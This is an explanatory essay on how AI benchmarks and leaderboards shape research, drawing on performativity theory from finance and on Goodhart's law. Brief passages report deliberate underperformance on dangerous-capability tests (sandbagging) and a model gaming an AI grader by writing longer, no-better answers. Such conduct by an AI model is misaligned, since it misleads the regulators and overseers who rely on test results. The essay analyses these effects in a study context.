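# Benchmarks and leaderboards as targets that shape AI research

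## Benchmarks, leaderboards and how a score becomes a goal

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. The tasks may be school mathematics problems, photographs to sort into categories, or bugs to fix in a computer program. Researchers score every model on the same tasks by the same rule, then rank the models by score. Developers quote these scores when they release a model. They also use them much earlier, when they choose which ideas to pursue, which data to train on and which version of a model to release, so the benchmark influences the models it measures.

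### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a problem, a body of data split into a training set and a test set, a metric, and a public ranking. Its example is MNIST, a benchmark from 1998 in which a model has to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. The model learns from the labelled images in the training set and is then tested on the images in the test set, which it has not seen. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that the model identifies correctly, and the ranking lists models by accuracy. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, so researchers can no longer use MNIST to compare good methods.

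Benchmarks for language models look more like school exams. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems in grade-school arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model has to find how many each person eats. The solution takes three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6. The model writes out its working, but the scorer checks only the final answer, giving one point for 6 and none for anything else.

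Grading only the final answer is easy and leaves no room for argument, but it ignores the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. These earn full marks, while a solution that is sound until an error in the last division gets zero. Scores also depend on the conditions of the test. When the same researchers trained a mid-sized model to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

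Written out, the score on *n* test questions is an average:

score = (1/*n*) × Σ *s*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is a question, *yᵢ* its correct answer and *f*(*xᵢ*) the model's answer, and *s* is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who count errors rather than points, give three conditions under which this average fairly estimates how the model would do on new questions of the same kind. The test questions must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be independent random draws from a single population of questions, and there must be enough of them. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on a 1,000-question test has a standard error of a little over one percentage point, so a half-point lead is weak evidence that it is better than another model.

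The first condition was easy to meet when a benchmark came with a training set that everybody used. Developers of large language models now train on vast amounts of web text and choose the rest of the data themselves, so a benchmark's maker usually controls only the test.

### What a score is supposed to measure

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or, on some sites, by users' votes. The state of the art (SOTA) is the best published score on a benchmark, and researchers also use the term for the model that achieved it.

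GSM8K's word problems stand in for a broader ability, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) identifies as multi-step mathematical reasoning. The ability that a benchmark is meant to measure is called its construct, a term from psychological testing, where a person's success at completing number sequences stands in for general cognitive ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about the construct, and even a perfectly accurate score can lack it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on AIME questions do not predict how well it will calculate with large numbers.

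*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. Most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition, and the model had learned to detect the tube. Its performance dropped by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. The original score was close to useless for doctors, who want to find the patients who don't have a drain yet.

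Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures the ability it claims to measure. About a fifth did not define that ability, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These figures are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The 53.4% is also a generous count, because it includes any article that presented evidence, however weak.

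### From speech recognition to software agents

Benchmarks came into computing as a way for buyers to choose between computers by running the same program on each, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). AI research adopted the idea after researchers had repeatedly promised more than they delivered. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work the US defence research agency DARPA supported, assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Researchers also kept predicting that machine translation and object recognition were only a few years away, and DARPA's staff had no agreed way to tell whether the research they paid for was making progress.

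The agency responded in the late 1980s with the Common Task Framework, which Fred Jelinek of IBM had been promoting since the middle of the decade. The funder defines a narrow problem, gives everyone the same data and scores each system on material its builders have not seen. *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, by Charles Wayne, who managed the programmes, describes the evaluations under way in 1991. Speech systems transcribed commands read aloud, and then spontaneous questions about flights, which were harder. Text systems read naval messages or news reports and filled in database entries. AT&T took part in the speech tests voluntarily, so even then a good result had value apart from the grant.

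Speech researchers at first complained about being evaluated twice a year, but before long they were testing their own systems every hour. Shared data and an automatic score had made hill climbing possible, which means making a small change, keeping it if the score rises, and repeating. Researchers were by then using the score to guide their work as well as to measure it. Funding came to depend on scores too. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers recalled that DARPA had once given out "patient money" and asked for no deliverables. One of them attributed the change to Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, and summed up his attitude as "show me the metrics".

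Other branches of machine learning developed in the same way. Researchers had long split data into training and test sets, but *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) identifies the reuse of the same datasets as common benchmarks as the step that transformed the field. The best-known result of this kind came in 2012 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that models must sort into predefined classes. AlexNet, an eight-layer neural network, beat its rivals by a wide margin. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun later called it the catalyst of the deep learning revolution, as *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports, although the shift drew on many other contributions. Researchers who had ignored neural networks turned to them, in large part because of AlexNet's leaderboard score.

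Because language models can attempt almost any written task, their developers needed broader tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) combined many existing tests, including GSM8K, into a single suite. These tests soon became too easy. Leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU when Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists for *Humanity's Last Exam*. One question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in the hummingbird supports. The organisers rejected any question that leading models could already answer, which partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 2.7%. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. They also warned that a high score would show expert performance on closed academic questions but not,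 by itself, an ability to do research.

By October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had moved the full exam to its list of "legacy" evaluations and was using 1,000 of its questions instead. The firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, describes an index of nine tests, six of which have the model work with software tools. Most of these test agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives the model 66 jobs to do on a computer's command line, and a job counts if the result passes a set of automatic checks. FrontierCode 2.0 asks for 132 changes to open-source programs. Automatic tests and a second AI model with a marking scheme grade each change, and a change that fails on any essential point scores zero. Such tasks are much closer to paid work than Beth's cookies are. They are also expensive to write, so there are few of them, which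 makes the scores noisy. With 66 tasks and a success rate near one half, the standard error is about six percentage points.

### Who relies on the scores

Researchers routinely use benchmarks to check whether a new method beats the old one. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy, and found that the researchers were the most content with benchmarks. One researcher said that a paper that does not beat the benchmark will not get published. This suits reviewers too, because a new state-of-the-art result is a reason for acceptance that any colleague can check, and it spares them the harder judgement of whether the idea is good. Occasionally the reward is far larger than a publication. Freiesleben and Zezulka point to the 2024 Nobel Prize for John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, whose models had far outperformed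 earlier methods on CASP, a long-running benchmark for predicting protein structure.

Companies use high scores to attract customers and investors and to show that they are ahead of competitors, according to the literature that Eriksson and colleagues reviewed. By one estimate, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a test of general reasoning. A research scientist in industry told Hardy and colleagues about late nights in the final days before a release, when the scores were disappointing and the team tried to slip in another saved version of the model. Published scores can be hard to compare. In one week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 looked the best at agentic coding on the published scores. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, doubted that conclusion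 because companies disclose so little about the prompts, tools and surrounding software behind each score.

Buyers still use benchmark scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external scores had become a routine input to choosing a model. A high score gives a buyer an easy way to justify the purchase to colleagues. The product staff whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed relied on scores less. They reported that a poor score could end a project but a good one did not guarantee a launch, and many ran their own tests before deciding. The two findings would be consistent if companies used scores to shortlist models and then chose among them on other grounds. Companies selling models would then still have a reason to compete for high scores.

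Regulators were the last to adopt benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks and in showing that high-risk systems are accurate and robust. A score gives regulators something definite to attach a legal duty to. A high score for accuracy helps a company comply, but a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities may bring closer supervision. Eriksson and colleagues discuss the resulting temptation to underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging.

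None of these people can observe mathematical reasoning or skill in software engineering directly, so they reward the score that stands for it. A developer who raises the score is rewarded whether or not the ability has improved. Lambert (2026) observed in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive but follows a clear playbook, while making meaningful benchmarks at the frontier has no such playbook. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls benchmarks the rulers of AI in both senses of the word, because they measure the field and govern it.

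When developers aim at a test, their models may acquire the ability it names or may only score higher on it. The first outcome is called Barnesian performativity, and the second is known as Goodhart's law.

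## Performativity: when using a description makes it truer

Some beliefs are true because people hold them. The sociologist Barry Barnes built a theory of society on such beliefs in "Social Life as Bootstrapped Induction" (1983), and money is the easiest example. A shopkeeper accepts a £10 note because she expects her supplier to accept it from her, and the supplier accepts it because he expects the same of his landlord. They are right to believe that the note is money, but only because enough people share that belief and act on it. If everybody stopped, the same note would no longer be money.

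Most things that natural scientists study do not depend on what people think of them. Halley's Comet would keep to its orbit whatever astronomers believed, whereas a financial exchange exists only as long as people keep trading there, as the sociologist Healy pointed out in a 2006 essay. Barnes was extending an older idea, the self-fulfilling prophecy, which Robert K. Merton had described in 1948. In Merton's example, a false rumour that a bank is about to fail leads its customers to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton thought of such prophecies as false beliefs that come true. Daya Krishna objected in 1971 that a bank also stays open because its customers believe it is sound and leave their money there. Barnes agreed that self-validating beliefs need not begin as errors, and on his account they make up much of ordinary social life.

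Barnes wrote about beliefs that whole communities share. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of science, asked whether people's use of a scientific model could validate it in a similar way.

### MacKenzie's four kinds of performativity

The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances that do something instead of reporting something. Saying "I apologise", for example, is itself the apology. In 1998 the sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics, arguing that economics shapes the economy as well as observing it. This claim is broad, and MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, divided it into four kinds of performativity, some of which include others.

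Generic performativity, the broadest kind, means that people such as traders or regulators use some aspect of economics, whether a theory, a model, a procedure or a data set. Researchers can usually establish this by looking at what people do and the software they use to do it.

Effective performativity means that using a theory makes a difference to what happens. It is harder to establish than use alone, because people may have got the same result without the theory. The American government used game theory to design its auctions of radio frequencies, and MacKenzie cites two critics who in effect suggest that the outcome would have been much the same without it.

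Barnesian performativity is a special case of effective performativity in which using a model "makes economic processes more like their depiction by economics". In counterperformativity, using the model makes those processes less like their depiction. Both require a change in fit, meaning how well the model matches its target.

MacKenzie gave three reasons for not calling the Barnesian kind a self-fulfilling prophecy. He wanted a name that shows it to be one form of something more general, the process by which economics becomes part of the infrastructure of markets. The word "prophecy" can suggest that only beliefs are involved, but a model may be built into a computer program or a routine, where it affects the decisions of people who doubt it or have never heard of it. And Merton's phrase suggests that the original idea was wrong or arbitrary, which MacKenzie did not want to imply about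 the theories he studied.

He proposed testing for Barnesian performativity by comparing a market before and after traders widely adopt a model. If prices have moved towards the model, that is consistent with Barnesian performativity but does not prove it, since they may have moved for other reasons.

### How traders brought option prices into line with a formula

MacKenzie's main case is a formula for pricing options. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price (the strike price) on or before a set date. Suppose a share trades at $100 and an investor buys the right to purchase it for $100 in a year. If the share rises to $130, the option is worth $30, and if it falls to $70, the option is worth nothing. The right price for the option today is not obvious.

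Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published an answer in 1973, and Robert C. Merton, the son of Robert K. Merton, refined the argument for it. They showed that under certain assumptions a trader can copy an option exactly by holding some shares, borrowing some cash and continually adjusting the mix as the share price moves. The option and the copy always pay the same, so they should cost the same. Otherwise traders would buy the cheaper one and sell the dearer one for a riskless profit, which is known as arbitrage, until the gap closed. The cost of the copy therefore gives the price of the option. In the simplest case, where the strike price equals the current share price and the interest rate is zero, the Black-Scholes formula reduces to:

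price = *S* × (2*N*(*σ*√*T* / 2) − 1)

*S* is the share price, *T* is the number of years until the option expires, and *N*(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. *σ* is the share's volatility, or how much its price tends to fluctuate in a year. For a one-year option on a $100 share, the formula gives $7.97 if volatility is 20% and $11.92 if it is 30%.

Volatility is the only input to the formula that a trader cannot look up. But traders can work backwards from an option's market price to the volatility that would justify it, which is called the "implied volatility". In this example, an option that sells for $11.92 has an implied volatility of 30%. Since volatility is a property of the share, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. The main test of the model became whether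 a graph of implied volatility against strike price was a flat line.

The model also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that share prices follow a random walk in which extreme jumps are very rare, and that traders pay no fees, can borrow any amount at the interest rate on the safest debt, and can sell borrowed shares without penalty. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, calls the assumptions about market conditions "wildly unrealistic" for 1973.

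At first the prices did not fit the formula well either. Black and Scholes tested it on a New York broker's records and found only approximate agreement. The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first organised exchange devoted to options, opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein, a trader who had paid Scholes and Merton for theoretical prices, found that call options were selling for 30–40% more than those prices. At that premium, the $7.97 option in the example above would sell for about $10.76. MacKenzie and the literary theorist Bamford recount in New Left Review that Gladstein rang Scholes in a panic and told him the model was a joke. Scholes checked it and assured him that it was right, and Gladstein rushed to ask his firm for more money so that he could sell the overpriced options.

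Traders who sold options that were too expensive according to the model pushed prices down towards the model's values. Black made this easier by selling sheets of theoretical prices that traders could use on the exchange floor. He told subscribers to look for two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, then buy the one with the lower figure and sell the other. If the figures were 25% and 30%, buying would raise the first and selling would lower the second. This practice, known as spreading, flattened the line of implied volatilities, which should be flat under the model.

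The economist Mark Rubinstein looked for the same discrepancies when he tested the model on Chicago trades from August 1976 to August 1978, and the model broadly passed. Traders had probably helped it to pass, because by then they had a financial reason to find and remove departures from the flat line. They were trying to make money, as they had been before, and did not have to believe in the theory.

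Some of the model's assumptions also became more realistic, partly because people used it. American rules limited how much investors could borrow to buy shares, but regulators let professional options dealers borrow the full amount as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the hedge the model prescribed. The model also made options more respectable. The exchange's lawyer, Burton Rissman, recalled that officials had once worried about gambling and that Black-Scholes ended that worry.

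According to MacKenzie, the gaps between Chicago prices and the model became too small to matter economically in the second half of the 1970s. By 1986, prices of options on share indices typically deviated from the model by less than 1%. Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide* takes this figure from *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, 2003), the fullest history of the exchange.

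The general fall in prices is weak evidence of performativity. Options had moved from an informal market, where brokers often sold them to the public, to an exchange where professionals competed to sell them. This would have lowered prices without any formula. The flattening of implied volatility is better evidence, because it is the specific change that Black's instructions would produce. MacKenzie and Bamford consider it the feature of prices most likely to have come from use of the model, though they present this as a hypothesis.

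### The crash of 1987 and other cases of counterperformativity

The close fit ended on 19 October 1987. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, its largest ever one-day fall, and futures contracts on another index, the S&P 500, fell by 29%. If share prices had followed the random walk assumed in the model, the probability of such a large fall in the futures would have been 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

Use of the model may have made the crash worse. A put option protects an investor against a fall in prices by giving the right to sell at a set price, but it is expensive. In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that investors could approximate a put by trading as the model described. This strategy, which became known as portfolio insurance, required them to sell more and more as prices fell. One small investor can do this without affecting the market, but by 1987 large institutions were doing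 it at the same time. Their sales pushed prices down, which required them to sell again. On the day of the crash, Leland's trader said that making all the required sales would send prices to zero.

To the extent that these sales deepened the crash, traders following the model helped cause the kind of jump that it treats as practically impossible. Nobody knows how much they contributed. In option prices, the flat line gave way to a slope, with higher implied volatility for options that protect against a large fall, and the flat line has not returned. The slope is too steep to be just a correction for crashes happening more often than the model assumes. MacKenzie suggests that it may be the options market's collective defence against another crisis of that size.

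Using a model can also make it less accurate when people game it. Before the 2007–08 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies used mathematical models to grade bundles of mortgages and other debts, and they let the banks that assembled the bundles download the software. Riskier debts pay more interest, so the banks searched for the highest-paying bundle that would still get a top grade, which in practice meant the riskiest one. The grades stayed much the same while the debts behind them got worse. Securities made from high-risk mortgages defaulted at around a hundred times the rate in a 2006 model from the agency Standard & Poor's. MacKenzie and Bamford argue that the model's assumptions had been defensible given earlier experience, but failed because people built securities to exploit them.

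Counterperformativity can even be deliberate. The Options Clearing Corporation, which stands behind every option traded on an American exchange, requires traders' firms to deposit money against possible losses. It realised that a risk model based on the bell curve could make a crisis worse, because the model's estimate of risk would soar after an extreme price movement and firms would suddenly face huge demands for cash. Hoping to make the market safer, the corporation switched to a model that assumes extreme movements are much more common, so that a shock hardly changes its estimate of risk.

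### Objections to the theory

Philosophers and historians have criticised both the word "performativity" and the claim it describes. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, argues that MacKenzie confuses causing something with constituting it. Saying "I promise" constitutes a promise, because saying it is making the promise. Publishing an option formula affects prices only if people learn the formula, believe it or build it into software, and then trade on it, and each of these steps is an ordinary cause. Mäki adds that on MacKenzie's definitions physics ought to "perform" bridges, because engineers use physics to build them.

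MacKenzie and Bamford concede the main point, that traders using a model are not like a monarch who makes a man an outlaw by declaring him one. They say they study causal effects, which historians have to trace from incomplete evidence. Mäki's bridge example is a good argument against the broader definitions of performativity, since engineers use physics and it makes a difference, but it doesn't count against Barnesian performativity. The option formula described prices more accurately after traders had used it, whereas building a bridge with the laws of mechanics doesn't make those laws more accurate.

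*On Performativity* (Brisset, 2017) challenges the history more directly, arguing that the Black-Scholes model never became self-fulfilling. Brisset takes the 1987 crash as proof that the financial world never matched the theory behind the model. He is right about the random walk assumption, and MacKenzie himself had written that it, unlike the assumptions about fees and borrowing, had not become truer. But MacKenzie's definition requires only that the market become more like the model, and for about a decade option prices did. The crash shows that a model's predictions can become more accurate while one of its basic assumptions stays false, and that this accuracy may not last.

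Healy doubts that performativity adds much to what sociologists already know. The claim is trivial if it means only that people act on ideas, since that is true of every social practice, and false if it means that any formula would come true once enough important people adopted it. MacKenzie agrees that not every formula would come true. If Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake and published a formula that gave half the correct price, traders who used it to sell the $7.97 option for about $4 would have lost money systematically, and others would have profited at their expense until the formula fell out of use.

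Healy concludes that the formula succeeded largely because it was a real discovery about how to trade options under the rules of the time. He compares it to a trick that lets whoever starts a game always win, so that players who know it can't go on playing as they did before. This leaves room for performativity, because the discovery changed the market it was about. Healy's account also fits what happened after 1987, when prices moved away from the formula. They should have stayed close to it if it had been the true price of options all along and traders had merely taken time to learn it.

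Healy's argument and MacKenzie's are compatible. Traders kept using the formula because it made them money, and their trades made it more accurate. A model therefore needs some merit of its own before its use can make it truer, and that merit depends on conditions that may change.

### What the description refers to

MacKenzie wrote his definitions for economics, and they leave some boundaries unclear. For example, it is hard to say where generic performativity ends and effective performativity begins, because traders are part of the market, so a trader who adopts a new model has already changed the market a little. Ortmann (2026), in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, replaces MacKenzie's scheme with one that applies to any science and depends on a claim's referent, the thing the claim is about.

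In Ortmann's scheme a claim is generically performative if making or spreading it has any effect on the world. It is reflexively performative if it affects its own referent in a way that bears on whether the claim is true or accurate. It is constitutively performative if making the claim creates its referent. Ortmann arranges these by "referent malleability", the degree to which making a claim changes what it refers to. When astronomers declared that Pluto is not a planet, they changed textbooks but did nothing to Pluto, so malleability was zero. An economist who says that a bank is unstable may frighten its customers and make it less stable, which is partial malleability. It is complete for someone who says "I resign", because saying so is the resignation. (Declaring a model the state of the art in AI research may have something of this character, since the status depends on recognition.)

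Reflexive performativity covers both the Barnesian kind and counterperformativity. Ortmann also thinks Mäki read Austin too narrowly. Austin came to hold that every statement is an act, and he distinguished what a speaker does in saying something from the effects that follow. MacKenzie was studying those effects.

Under the new scheme, anyone who calls a claim performative must say what the claim refers to, and this raises a difficulty for the Black-Scholes case. The formula can be read as advice about the rational price, given a certain volatility and set of assumptions. Trading doesn't change whether that advice is correct, so on this reading the formula was at most generically performative. The formula can also be read as a description of prices in Chicago, and its fit to those prices did change. Black and Scholes used it in both ways in their original paper. MacKenzie's case depends on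 the second reading, which is reasonable, since Rubinstein and others tested the formula against actual prices. By the same standard, a benchmark would be reflexively performative only if its use changed the ability it is meant to measure.

Practical advice can change what people do without becoming any truer. If a doctor tells a patient that exercise would lengthen her life, she may start running, but the link between exercise and life expectancy stays the same. An epidemiologist's forecast is different if it depends on how many people will keep their distance from each other. People who read the forecast may become more careful, and that may make it wrong.

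### Performative power

The same prediction can have a large effect or none. If a stranger on a bus says that a bank will collapse tomorrow, nothing happens, but a famous group of economists could start a bank run by saying the same thing. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen concludes that a performative effect depends on the content of a representation (such as a model, prediction or classification) and on the representation's performative power, its capacity to influence what it represents.

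Performative power in turn depends on reach, acceptance and relevance. Reach is how many people, and which people, encounter the representation. Acceptance is how much they believe it. Relevance is whether it concerns something they care about and can act on. All three are necessary. For example, a forecast that a cryptocurrency's price is about to soar could reach millions of people and convince them all, yet have no effect on the price if none of them would ever buy cryptocurrency.

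Van Basshuysen measures performative power by comparing the actual outcome with a baseline, the outcome that would have occurred if nobody had issued the representation. The further the outcome is from the baseline, the greater the power. The baseline is hard to estimate because nobody observes it once the representation has been issued.

A poor representation can still gain a great deal of influence. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrink when public debt exceeds 90% of national income, and politicians in several countries cited the result to justify spending cuts. Three years later Thomas Herndon and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and other flaws that seriously weakened the result. Van Basshuysen thinks cases like this one are the danger, and that performativity is not a problem in itself. Some performative predictions are accurate,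 and a forecaster can try to find them.

### Predictions that allow for their own effects

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that businesses would respond to any published economic forecast and so make it wrong, and that a corrected forecast would provoke a new response, and so on without end. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecast can often be correct even after people react to it. At least one such forecast exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and both stay within fixed limits.

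Take a festival whose organisers publish a forecast of attendance each year. If they published nothing, 10,000 people would come. A forecast of a big crowd makes the festival sound exciting, and every 2,000 people in the forecast attract another 1,000. In thousands:

attendance = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

In the first year the organisers forecast 10, which would have been correct if they hadn't published it. Because they publish it, 15 come. They use each year's result as the next year's forecast, so in the second year they forecast 15 and get 17.5. The error halves each year, and the figures settle at 20, because a forecast of 20 produces a result of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

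Now suppose that the public dislikes crowds, so attendance falls by 1,000 for every 2,000 people forecast. The coefficient becomes −0.5, and the first forecast of 10,000 is self-defeating, because only 5,000 come. When the organisers forecast 5,000 the following year, 7,500 come.

| Year | Forecast (+0.5) | Attendance (+0.5) | Forecast (−0.5) | Attendance (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
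| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.38 | 6.25 | 6.88 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The second festival's forecasts also reach a correct value, 6.67, after overshooting in alternate directions. So organisers can still forecast accurately when the public reacts against a forecast, but the obvious forecast will be wrong and they have to find one that allows for the reaction.

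The coefficient summarises the forecast's performative power. If only half as many people saw the first festival's forecast and the coefficient fell to 0.25, attendance would settle at about 13,300 instead of 20,000. If people reacted strongly enough to make the coefficient exactly 1, attendance would exceed every forecast by 10,000 until the site was full.

Sudden reactions can be worse, because there may be no correct forecast. Suppose drivers all take a road unless the published chance of a traffic jam is above 50%, in which case they avoid it. The real chance of a jam is 90% when they take the road and 10% when they avoid it. Any forecast above 50% is therefore too high, and any other forecast is too low.

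Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a general form for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their subject is a predictive model whose use changes the data it has to predict, as when a bank's credit scores affect who can repay. Write *θ* for the model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the outcomes that occur once people have reacted to it. The model is "performatively stable" at *θ*\* if

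*θ*\* = the *θ* that minimises the average error on outcomes drawn from *D*(*θ*\*)

In words, no other settings would do better on the outcomes that the model has helped to produce, so retraining would leave it unchanged. At the first festival, the best forecast of attendance is the attendance itself, so a stable forecast satisfies forecast = 10 + 0.5 × forecast, which gives 20. Developers often retrain a model on recent data and release it again, as the festival's organisers did with their forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges on a stable model under certain conditions, including that outcomes do not respond too strongly to the model. In the festival example, the coefficient on the forecast has to lie between −1 and 1.

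A stable forecast is accurate, but its accuracy is not evidence that the forecasters knew what would have happened without it. If the first festival's organisers had kept their forecast of 20,000 secret, only 10,000 people would have come. Someone who sees only a forecast of 20,000 and a crowd of 20,000 cannot tell whether the organisers foresaw the crowd or attracted half of it, unless they also know how many people would have come without the forecast.

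## Goodhart's law, and how to tell it apart from performativity

In the early 1970s many central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to count that money, and each country chose the measure that had had the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash would have disturbed them anyway, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had picked as targets.

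Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated this observation as a law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management" as the law's first appearance. In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he says he meant it humorously and had only limited evidence for it. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes him as saying he is better known for this throwaway line than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

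Goodhart's explanation is that people who have to meet a target change their behaviour to meet it. He adds that the authorities who set the target also want to report success, so they may do nothing when they notice somebody manipulating the figures.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar point about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart. Campbell's law is that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was an experiment in Texarkana, in which contractors gave extra lessons to struggling pupils and earned money for each pupil's gain on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. As a result, the scores no longer showed what the pupils knew, and the pupils had spent lessons on answers that were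 useless outside the test.

The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She observed that the more everyone expects students to get an upper-second-class degree, the less that grade distinguishes one student from another. The grade becomes a worse measure whether examiners have become generous or nearly all the students have become good, but the students have learned more only in the second case. The same ambiguity arises when every leading AI model scores above 90% on a benchmark.

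### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is a matter of statistics. A score reflects ability and also noise, such as luck with the particular questions, so anyone who picks the highest score is selecting for both. If ability and noise are independent and follow bell curves, the best estimate of a model's ability is:

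expected ability = average + (*A* / (*A* + *N*)) × (score − average)

*A* is the variance of ability among the competing models and *N* is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half, so only half of a leader's margin over the average is likely to be real.

A small benchmark such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a standard error of about six percentage points. Suppose the competing models' true success rates average 50%, also with a standard deviation of six points. A leader that scores 62% then has an expected true success rate of 56%, and a runner-up that scores 60% has an expected rate of 55%.

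The leader is still a buyer's best choice. Nobody has cheated or changed any of the models, so this kind of Goodhart effect involves no performativity. But because of it, a leader's score will usually fall on a second test, even if its developers did nothing wrong.

The damage can be much greater if some errors are very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how the correlation between a measure and a goal changes among only the highest scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors have a thick tail, meaning that huge ones are not so rare, the correlation among the top scorers can become negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when raising the measure further is merely useless, and strong when it does harm.

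Suppose that luck moves most models' scores by a point or two, but that a few developers gain 40 points by training on the answers. Those few will take the top places however capable their models are, and a buyer who picks the leader may do worse than one who picks at random from the top half. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when errors have thick tails, even a measure that has a 0.9 correlation with the goal may be unsafe for selecting any group smaller than the top 49%.

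In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the relationship can change sharply. For example, suppose the answer key to a mathematics benchmark is wrong on 2% of the questions. Up to 98%, models that are better at mathematics score higher. A model that answers every question correctly will score exactly 98%, so a model that scores 100% has reproduced the key's errors, most likely because it has seen the key.

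Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure by changing something that does not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Good answers may tend to be long because informative answers are long, so a program trained to grade answers may learn to reward length. A model trained to score highly with this program will then produce longer answers that are no better. The same could happen on a benchmark that uses an AI grader.

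This kind of route is not necessarily harmful. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains pupils in exam technique, which raises their marks in two exams. The correlation between the exams will probably fall, because good technique used to help only some pupils do well in both, and now all of them have it. The pupils may know as much as before, or more. Similarly, if developers teach every model to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format, MMLU scores may become less correlated with scores on other multiple-choice tests without the models losing any knowledge.

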